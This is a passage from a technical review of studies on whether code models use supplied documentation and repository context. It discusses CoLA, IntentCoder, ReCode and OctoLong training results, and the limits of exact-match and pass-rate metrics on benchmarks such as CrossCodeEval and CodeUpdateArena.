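For 404 bugs, the researchers could also compare prompts that included a test exposing the bug with prompts that contained only other tests. GPT-5 produced a passing patch for 59 bugs only when it had such a test and for 36 only when it didn't. For Claude, the numbers were 17 and 50, which suggests that it made little use of the most informative tests. However, a bug counted as fixed if any prompt of a given type led to a passing patch, so a type with more prompts had more chances to succeed.

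### When the documentation has changed

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use information they have been given, so every prompt includes the relevant information. The researchers collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, including NumPy and PyTorch, from versions released after December 2023. In 45 cases the library removed a function or deprecated it (marked it as due for removal) and recommended another. In 128 it modified a function, for instance by changing its parameters, and in 97 it added a new one.

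The 11 models were three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and GPT-4o mini. The open models had 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. All had training data that ended before December 2023, so many of the changes conflicted with what the models had learned. Each prompt was a request for a short program using the updated function. It included a brief description of the change, either alone or with the full documentation.

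The researchers report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of programs that use the update at least partly, as judged by GPT-5 mini, whose labels matched human labels 91.4% of the time. The executable rate is the share of those programs that run without an error. The table gives averages over the 11 models, first with the brief description and then with full documentation. The figures for each kind of change are calculated from the published results.

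| Change | Adopted the update | Ran, among those that adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed function | 59% → 95% | 46% → 77% |
| Modified function | 77% → 87% | 44% → 58% |
| New function | 88% → 97% | 38% → 64% |
| Average | 74.6% → 92.9% | 42.6% → 66.4% |

The executable rate leaves out programs that ignored the update, so it overstates success. According to the published counts, the share of all programs that used the update and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. A program can also run without an error and still give the wrong result.

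Much of the improvement came from supplying missing information. A one-sentence notice about a new function may not list its parameters, so a model without the documentation has to guess them. Failures that remain with full documentation are better evidence that a model is not using its context. With that documentation, modified functions had the lowest scores, possibly because models had memorized the old parameters. The documentation did not help every model. Among CodeLlama-13B's programs that adopted a modified function, the share that ran fell from 42% to 14% when the prompt included the documentation.

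Ashik and colleagues counted calls to old functions under their best prompt, which supplied the full documentation and told the model to reason first and then check its code against the update. Of 2,970 programs, 195 did not adopt the update. About 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new, together about 2% of all programs. Another 82 left out the update altogether, and some of these could also count as calling an old function. For example, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new `unique_values` and wrote the older `unique` instead.

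Misusing the right function was more common than writing the old call. Another 781 programs adopted the update but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%, while 47.9% had nothing to do with the update. The instructions to reason and check raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to about 73.9% without adding any documentation, so the models had not been making full use of the information they already had. But the check also asked for valid, runnable Python, so some of the gain may come from fixing errors unrelated to the update.

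Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, created a more artificial conflict. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve a problem, then told them that a function or operator in their solution was deprecated or had a replacement. All three mostly kept using it. They kept operators most often, which is understandable because Python is very unlikely to deprecate one. The 3B and 8B models followed the notices more often than the 1B model, but on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models relied more on memory.

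### Code that an agent has read but does not use

Coding agents can open files and run commands themselves, so code may be missing from their context because they never looked for it. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded which functions agents read, to distinguish code they never read from code they read but didn't use. Their benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 series of five programming tasks in real Python repositories, and each task builds on the agent's earlier work. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each with two sets of tools.

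For each task, a reference solution determined which existing functions the agent should call. On average, agents read 83.6% of the relevant functions from the original repository in the first task but only 35.4% in the fifth, so much of that code was missing from their context. Agents read nearly all of the relevant functions that they had written themselves, yet the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. They therefore left some functions unused that were in their context, although a function counted as read if the agent had opened even one line of it. An agent might also have had a good reason to depart from the reference solution.

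Showing Qwen3.7-plus the full source code of its earlier functions did not make it reuse them more often. It reused 30.0% of them when the prompt did not mention them, 29.2% when the prompt contained their source code, and 67.8% when the prompt listed their names and what they did. Only the prompt with the list also included an instruction encouraging reuse, which may explain part of the difference.

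Models also leave code unused when it is in the prompt. In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) gave models the helpers that each reference solution needed. GPT-4o called 81.4% of them, but only 37.1% of its solutions passed the tests.

### What test results can show

Tests check how code behaves on particular inputs, so the copied price formatting in the shop example would pass them. In RepoReuse, the share of task series containing a rewritten copy of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. In the program-repair study, 16.4% of the faulty patches passed all the developers' tests. One of these patches prevented a crash by adding a special case for empty data, whereas the developers had corrected the way the program copied all data.

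METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Maintainers can reject a patch for many reasons, so this figure does not measure how often patches were inconsistent with their repository. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

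*SWE-Gate* (2026) tests whether code meets reviewers' requirements separately from whether it works. In one example, a contributor's first version resolved the issue, but a reviewer pointed out that it would break a public interface and recommended adding a parameter instead.

Failing a test doesn't prove inconsistency either. A function can call every helper correctly and still add the tax twice. The test may also be too strict. OpenAI warns of this risk with tests taken from pull requests, the changes that developers propose to a project, because developers wrote those tests to check one specific change. If a test for the shop required a function name that the request never mentioned, correct code under another name would fail without contradicting anything the model had read.

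## Training experiments on code and tests on unseen repositories

If a coding model reads a helper function but writes its own version anyway, giving it more files to read won't help. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to use cross-file context, which is code from other files in the repository. Their results come mostly from open code models released in 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters.

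The training is useful only if it works on projects that were not in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on the online shop from the earlier example. A test could then use any of the following, in rough order of distance from the training data:

- a new file in the same shop
- a new repository, such as a hotel's booking system
- a new programming language
- a new library, or a change to a familiar one
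- a new task, such as writing a whole function after training only on finishing lines

A new file from a repository used in training is a weak test, because the model may have memorized the names of the repository's helper functions and could call them without using the prompt.

### Choosing lines that need another file

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced a training method called CoLA in *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*. They suspect that pretraining teaches models to rely on nearby code. In one of their examples, a model has to finish `process_data`, a function that computes a hash (a number derived from the data). Another file in the prompt defines the project's own hash function, `_hash_naive`.

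| Writer | What the next line adds to `hashed_value` |
|---|---|
| The human developer | `_hash_naive(data[i])` |
| aiXcoder-7B after CoLA | `_hash_naive(data[i])` |
| aiXcoder-7B | `data[i] * i` |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | `data[i] * 31 ** i` |

CoLA's dataset has 120,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples from 2,000 public repositories in Python, Java, C++ and Go. Each sample contains the code before and after a gap, along with code from other files, which averages 12,000 tokens and can exceed 128,000. The researchers chose gaps that the other files help to fill. Some are lines that call a function defined in another file, and the rest are longer spans that resemble a snippet elsewhere in the repository. Goyal and colleagues had a similar aim when they filtered out training examples that a model could answer without its context.

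Li and colleagues first trained aiXcoder-7B on half of the samples with SFT. For the other half, the tuned model wrote ten completions per gap. For DPO, they paired up to three wrong completions per gap, as rejected answers, with the human code as the preferred answer, which produced about 75,000 pairs. During DPO, the human code became more likely and the rejected code less likely, so the training avoided making both less likely. However, any completion that did not contain the human code word for word counted as wrong, so some rejected answers may have been correct code written differently.

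### New repositories and new languages

The trained model, aiXcoder-7B-v2, did better on all four languages in CoLA's own test set. The table shows percentages before and after training. The last column counts a call as correct if the model chose the right function, whatever arguments it supplied.

| Language | Function calls, exact match | Spans, exact match | Right function name |
|---|---|---|---|
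| Python | 62.5 → 69.7 | 48.6 → 58.2 | 83.4 → 94.4 |
| Java | 73.3 → 78.5 | 68.8 → 74.8 | 86.5 → 92.4 |
| C++ | 56.0 → 64.1 | 52.9 → 61.1 | 76.6 → 87.7 |
| Go | 62.3 → 68.2 | 65.2 → 73.8 | 76.4 → 81.3 |

The headline gain of 19.7% is the relative improvement on Python spans, equivalent to 9.6 percentage points. Training removed about two thirds of the wrong function names in Python but only about a fifth in Go.

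All the test repositories date from after March 2024, when the training data of the newest model in the study ended. This makes it less likely that a model saw the code in pretraining. But Li and colleagues do not state that CoLA's training samples came from repositories outside the test set.

Their results on *CrossCodeEval* (2023) are better evidence because they removed its repositories from the training data. *CrossCodeEval* used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find places where a file uses code from another file. The table shows exact match in percent. The control is a copy of aiXcoder-7B trained with the original pretraining objective on the same number of extra tokens, taken from random files in CoLA's repositories.

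| Language | In CoLA's training data | Before | Control | After CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Yes | 31.22 | 32.26 | 40.52 |
| Java | Yes | 42.50 | 43.19 | 51.43 |
| TypeScript | No | 46.96 | 47.19 | 55.96 |
| C# | No | 46.32 | 47.16 | 55.88 |

The model gained about nine points in each of TypeScript and C#, as much as in the training languages, Python and Java, so what it learned does not depend on the syntax of those two languages. Before this training, it could already complete almost half of the gaps in TypeScript and C#, so the result does not show whether the gains would extend to a language it had never seen.

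CoLA also raised exact match on its own test set by 9 to 25 points for two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Code Llama-7B. Still, choosing a better starting model can matter as much as the training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 57.86% on C# without CoLA, two points above aiXcoder-7B-v2.

### What the other files contributed

The control shows that training on more code from the same repositories is not enough to produce these gains. On CoLA's own test, the control model did worse than the untrained model, scoring 47.1% on Go spans compared with 65.2%. Li and colleagues attribute its lower scores to slight overfitting, which seems insufficient to explain an 18-point drop.

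The control also differs from CoLA in format. CoLA's samples match the test's format, with a gap to fill and other files in the prompt, so the model could have learned that format as well as the use of cross-file context. A closer control would train the model to fill randomly chosen gaps in the same format.

Another of the published results suggests that the format, or better completion in general, accounts for much of the gain. Li and colleagues repeated their test with all the cross-file context removed, to check that CoLA had not damaged ordinary completion. These are the averages, in percent exact match:

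| Prompt | aiXcoder-7B | aiXcoder-7B-v2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With code from other files | 60.4 | 68.0 | 7.6 |
| Without it | 46.1 | 53.1 | 7.0 |
| Benefit of the other files | 14.3 | 14.9 | 0.6 |

The trained model improved almost as much without other files to read as with them. Having those files raised its score by 14.3 points before training and 14.9 after, so by this measure the model hardly became better at using them. It also improved from 43.2% to 51.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that involve no repository.

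This doesn't rule out a real improvement in the use of context. Gains on different items can produce similar averages, and the results for function names may differ, since a model can't easily guess a name like `_hash_naive`. Testing function names with and without the other files would help show whether the use of context improved, but the study reports those results only with the files present.

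SFT alone raised the average from 60.4% to 67.3%, and DPO then added 0.7 points. The choice of gaps to train on mattered much more than adding DPO. Training only on function calls lowered the average to 52.4%, and training only on spans left it at 60.2%. Calls usually fill one line while spans can fill several, so a model trained on only one kind may have learned the wrong length for the other.

### Resemblance to human code

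Code that exactly matches the developer's presumably fits the repository, but exact match scores all other code zero, whether or not it fits. In the hash example, the developer wrote `hashed_value += _hash_naive(data[i])`. The longer form `hashed_value = hashed_value + _hash_naive(data[i])` does the same thing but scores zero, as does a call to a function that doesn't exist. The lines that the two untrained models wrote also score zero, although they contradict nothing in the prompt and only leave the project's own function unused.

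In another CoLA example, the project keeps its files in the folder specified by `constants.USER_FOLDER`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the path `/user/data/data_storage.db` instead. This is closer to a real contradiction, since the program would look for its data in the wrong place.

The share of correct function names comes closer to measuring consistency than the share of exact matches, because it ignores differences in style. After training, 94.4% of the Python calls had the right name, but only 69.7% matched the human-written line exactly. About a quarter therefore had the right name but differed elsewhere, perhaps in a wrong argument, an equivalent argument or a space.

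Hai and colleagues had proposed a related measure in 2024 for their benchmark RepoExec. The dependency invocation rate is

rate = supplied helpers that the model's code uses / all supplied helpers

where the supplied helpers are the functions, classes and variables that the reference solution uses. A model that gets three helpers and calls two of them scores 67%. The measure has no penalty for invented functions or wrong arguments. In the shop example, `format_price(order.total, "EUR")` would receive full credit even though it breaks the function's signature.

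Hai and colleagues also fine-tuned four models with 2.7 to 15 billion parameters on about 150,000 functions from 1,555 popular repositories. Most of the functions were paired with the full code of the helpers they use. The rate rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, but the share of solutions that passed their tests rose by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. When the prompt contained only the helpers' signatures, the rate rose by 11 to 26 points and the pass rate by 1 to 5.

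The models may have learned to call every helper in the prompt instead of choosing the relevant ones. That is always a good strategy in the training data and the benchmark, because the human solution uses every helper shown. In a real project, most functions that a search retrieves are irrelevant. Hai and colleagues also do not describe removing the benchmark's repositories from the training set, so it is unclear whether they tested the models on unseen repositories.

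### Rewarding the right names

Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, used GRPO to train models they call IntentCoder. The model reads part of a file and code from other files, reasons briefly, and writes the next line. The main part of its reward is

reward = (1 + identifier score) · edit similarity

Edit similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer characters would have to change to turn the model's line into the human one. The identifier score is the F1 between the two lines' sets of names, such as those of variables, functions and classes.

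In one example from the paper, the correct line is `processPurchase(product, quantity)` and the model writes `processData(product, quantity)`. Changing one into the other takes 7 edits in a 34-character line, so the edit similarity is about 0.79. Two of the three names match, which gives an identifier score of 0.67 and a reward of about 1.32, compared with 2 for the correct line. The wrong call therefore gets 66% of the maximum reward, whereas it would get 79% with edit similarity alone. But the identifier score compares names with the human-written line, not with the repository, so it penalizes an invented function the same as a real function that is wrong for the job.

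Smaller rewards encourage the model to follow the response format and write a single line. The method also relaxes GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model on low-probability tokens that appeared in the model's better answers.

RepoBench (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) is a Java and Python benchmark for retrieval and next-line prediction across files. Dai and colleagues took 32,000 training examples and 6,000 test examples from it, and also tested the trained Qwen model on CrossCodeEval's Java problems. The table gives exact match in percent, with Java before Python in the two RepoBench columns.

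| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen on CrossCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 / 20.0 | 30.2 / 15.0 | 15.7 |
| SFT | 37.4 / 31.5 | 38.9 / 31.3 | 20.4 |
| CoLA's method | 38.8 / 33.0 | 35.2 / 30.2 | 23.2 |
| GRPO, exact-match reward | 37.5 / 35.1 | 35.5 / 34.7 | 22.0 |
| IntentCoder | 42.5 / 35.9 | 41.6 / 35.3 | 26.8 |

Dai and colleagues do not say whether the RepoBench training and test examples come from different repositories, so the RepoBench results may show transfer only to new lines or new files. CrossCodeEval is a separate benchmark, so the last column is better evidence of transfer to unseen repositories, although they don't report checking it for overlap with the training data either. SFT's gain fell from 10.6 points on RepoBench Java to 4.6 on CrossCodeEval, while IntentCoder's fell from 15.7 to 11.1.

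The special rewards helped mainly in Java. In Python, IntentCoder beat GRPO with a plain exact-match reward by less than one point with both models, a gap that could easily be chance with 3,000 test items. Some of the improvement over the untrained models probably has little to do with context. Without the single-line reward, models often kept writing past the requested line, which fails exact match.

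The table also includes an outside test of CoLA's method under its earlier name, CoLT. CoLT beat SFT by one to three points with Qwen but did worse than SFT with DeepSeek. This fits CoLA's own experiments, in which DPO contributed little.

The two studies' scores are not comparable. Li and colleagues report 42.59% for untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CrossCodeEval's Java problems, while Dai and colleagues report 10.33% with the same retrieval method. One likely reason is that CoLA's prompts, unlike IntentCoder's, include the code after the gap. Dai and colleagues also used the instruction-tuned version of the model and asked it to reason first.

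#### Completions that extra context made worse

Dai and colleagues also counted how often code from other files made a completion worse. On 3,000 Java problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without the IntentCoder training corrected 301 lines when this code was added, but got 128 wrong that it had previously got right. IntentCoder corrected 701 and got 58 wrong. Dai and colleagues conclude that the training makes models less prone to failures caused by context.

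The published numbers do not quite support that conclusion. IntentCoder got 1,274 of the 3,000 problems right. Subtracting its net gain of 643 leaves 631, which is the number the untrained model got right without the other files. The comparison therefore changes both the training and the context, and any training that made the model better at completing code would tend to reduce the 128. Measuring the harm from context alone would require running the trained model with and without the other files.

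### Following the documentation for a changed library

Completing a line in a new repository still resembles the training task. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a test that differs more from training. It trained models to update old code, then tested whether they could write new programs with library changes they had never seen.

To build the training set, they collected real changes from the release notes of nine Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. GPT-4 wrote a piece of code for each change in an old and a new version, and five students with a software background checked the results. The final set has 1,786 examples. In one, NumPy stops accepting two-dimensional vectors in its `cross` function, so the new code adds a zero to each vector:

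```python
# old
a = np.array([1, 2])
b = np.array([3, 4])
result = np.cross(a, b)

# new
a = np.array([1, 2, 0])
b = np.array([3, 4, 0])
result = np.cross(a, b)
```

The prompt contains the description of the change and the old code, and the model reasons and then writes the new version. If the output is valid Python, its main reward is

reward = 3.5 · edit similarity to the reference code − 1.5

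and otherwise it is −2. The model gains or loses another point depending on whether it follows the response format.

A model that ignored the change and returned the old code would still get a reward of 1.77 out of a possible 2, because the two versions above differ by only six characters out of about 90, a similarity of around 0.93. This is less harmful under GRPO, which scores answers relative to others in their group. If one answer in a group of eight adds the zeros and the other seven copy the old code, dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the copies had scored zero. But a correct answer that also renamed `result` to `cross_product` would score below the unchanged copy.

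Despite this weakness, the similarity reward worked better than an exact-match reward. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and GRPO, it raised the test score by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for exact match. Both rewards included a syntax check. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to groups of answers in which none matches exactly. GRPO learns nothing from these groups with an exact-match reward, but it can learn from them with a similarity reward because the scores usually differ.

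#### Results on invented updates

The test was *CodeUpdateArena* (2024), a benchmark of library updates that a language model invented, so they could not have been in any model's pretraining data. It has 670 programming problems involving changes to 54 functions. *CodeUpdateArena* studies ways of putting new knowledge into a model's weights, and reports that one simple baseline greatly outperformed placing the update in the prompt. Wu and colleagues instead place the update in the prompt and train the model to attend to it.

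The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, with the update in the prompt in every case. HumanEval+ tests general coding.

| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| SFT | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| ReCode with GRPO | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| ReCode with DAPO | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B v1.5, untrained | 59.1 | 71.3 |
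| SFT | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| ReCode with GRPO | 63.6 | 67.7 |
| ReCode with DAPO | 63.6 | 68.9 |

The best Qwen result slightly exceeds the 78.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an untrained reasoning model more than four times as large. ReCode also did much less damage to general coding than SFT. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so ReCode's losses in Qwen amount to three or four of them, while SFT's loss of 13.9 points amounts to about 23. (The paper prints this loss as 11.7, which does not match its own scores.)

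SFT used the same material but transferred poorly, and it made DeepSeek worse at the test task. Part of the difference may come from whether the models reasoned during training, rather than from the algorithm itself. The training examples contain the finished code but no reasoning, so SFT presumably taught the models to skip the reasoning that the test prompt asks for. ReCode lets a model write its own reasoning before the code.

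In one test problem, an invented update lets Python's `math.degrees` convert from gradians (400 to a circle). Before ReCode training, the Qwen model ignored the update and wrote its own conversion with the wrong factor. After training, it called the updated function. On 20 further problems that each involved several updates, the number solved rose from 7 to 12.

However, a model could also pass the tests by ignoring the update and writing the right conversion by hand. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses the same benchmark but reports the pass rate on tests that strictly require the new function. Wu and colleagues report ordinary pass rates, so part of their gain could come from better programming. Faults in the tests also affect scores. After the researchers corrected some of them, untrained DeepSeek-Coder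 scored 59.1%, compared with 46.8% in the original paper, a 12-point difference that is larger than any gain from training.

The test updates are synthetic, so they are certainly new to the model, but the libraries may not be. Wu and colleagues argue that the training and test data are separate because the training updates are real, but they do not say that the benchmark's seven packages differ from the nine in the training set. The result therefore shows transfer to new updates and a new task, and perhaps to new libraries.

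### From code to other tasks

The code that a file depends on often lies outside its repository, in the libraries it imports. *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) builds training data by following these dependencies. Starting from a Python file, its program finds each function the file calls, fetches the definition even if it is in another package, and repeats the process for up to ten steps. It places the definitions before the file, so the model reads each function before the code that calls it.

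The researchers used this material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It made up about 6 billion of 50 billion tokens, and every model then went through the same instruction tuning. For comparison, they trained a second 8-billion-parameter model on an existing mixture of long documents. These are the two models' scores:

| Test | Existing mixture | With OctoLong |
|---|---|---|
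| Finding a function from its description (RepoQA) | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench v2) | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL v3) | 57.7 | 61.7 |
| Helping a simulated user with tools (τ²-Bench) | 22.4 | 27.4 |

Scores rose on tasks very unlike the training data, most of all on the last test, in which a model works through many turns with a user. But Paul and colleagues replaced the whole mixture for this comparison, not just the 12% that came from OctoLong. The existing mixture had more than three times the new one's share of books and less than a quarter of its share of academic papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the linked code.

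### Ranking the tests by distance

The next table orders the main results by how much was new in the test. The experiments used different measures and starting models, so their scores can't show which method is best.

| What was new | Study and test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Files, possibly repositories | Dai and colleagues, RepoBench Java | 26.8 → 42.5 |
| Functions, possibly repositories | Hai and colleagues, pass rate of CodeLlama-13B | 38.7 → 38.9 |
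| Repositories | Li and colleagues, CrossCodeEval Python | 31.2 → 40.5 |
| Repositories and language | Li and colleagues, CrossCodeEval C# | 46.3 → 55.9 |
| Library changes and task | Wu and colleagues, CodeUpdateArena | 67.3 → 78.7 |
| Task, with no code repository | Paul and colleagues, τ²-Bench | 22.4 → 27.4 |

A new language was no harder than a new repository, at least for a model that already knew the language. The training methods differed more clearly when the task changed, since SFT on library updates helped one model a little and harmed the other.

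None of these studies measures how often a model's code contradicts the repository, although the tools to do so exist. Paul and colleagues build their data with a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a function call to its definition. A language server and a type checker, which tests whether a call fits a function's signature, could together check every call a model writes in an unfamiliar project. In the shop example, they would catch the invented `format_amount` and the missing `currency=`, but not the copied price formatting.
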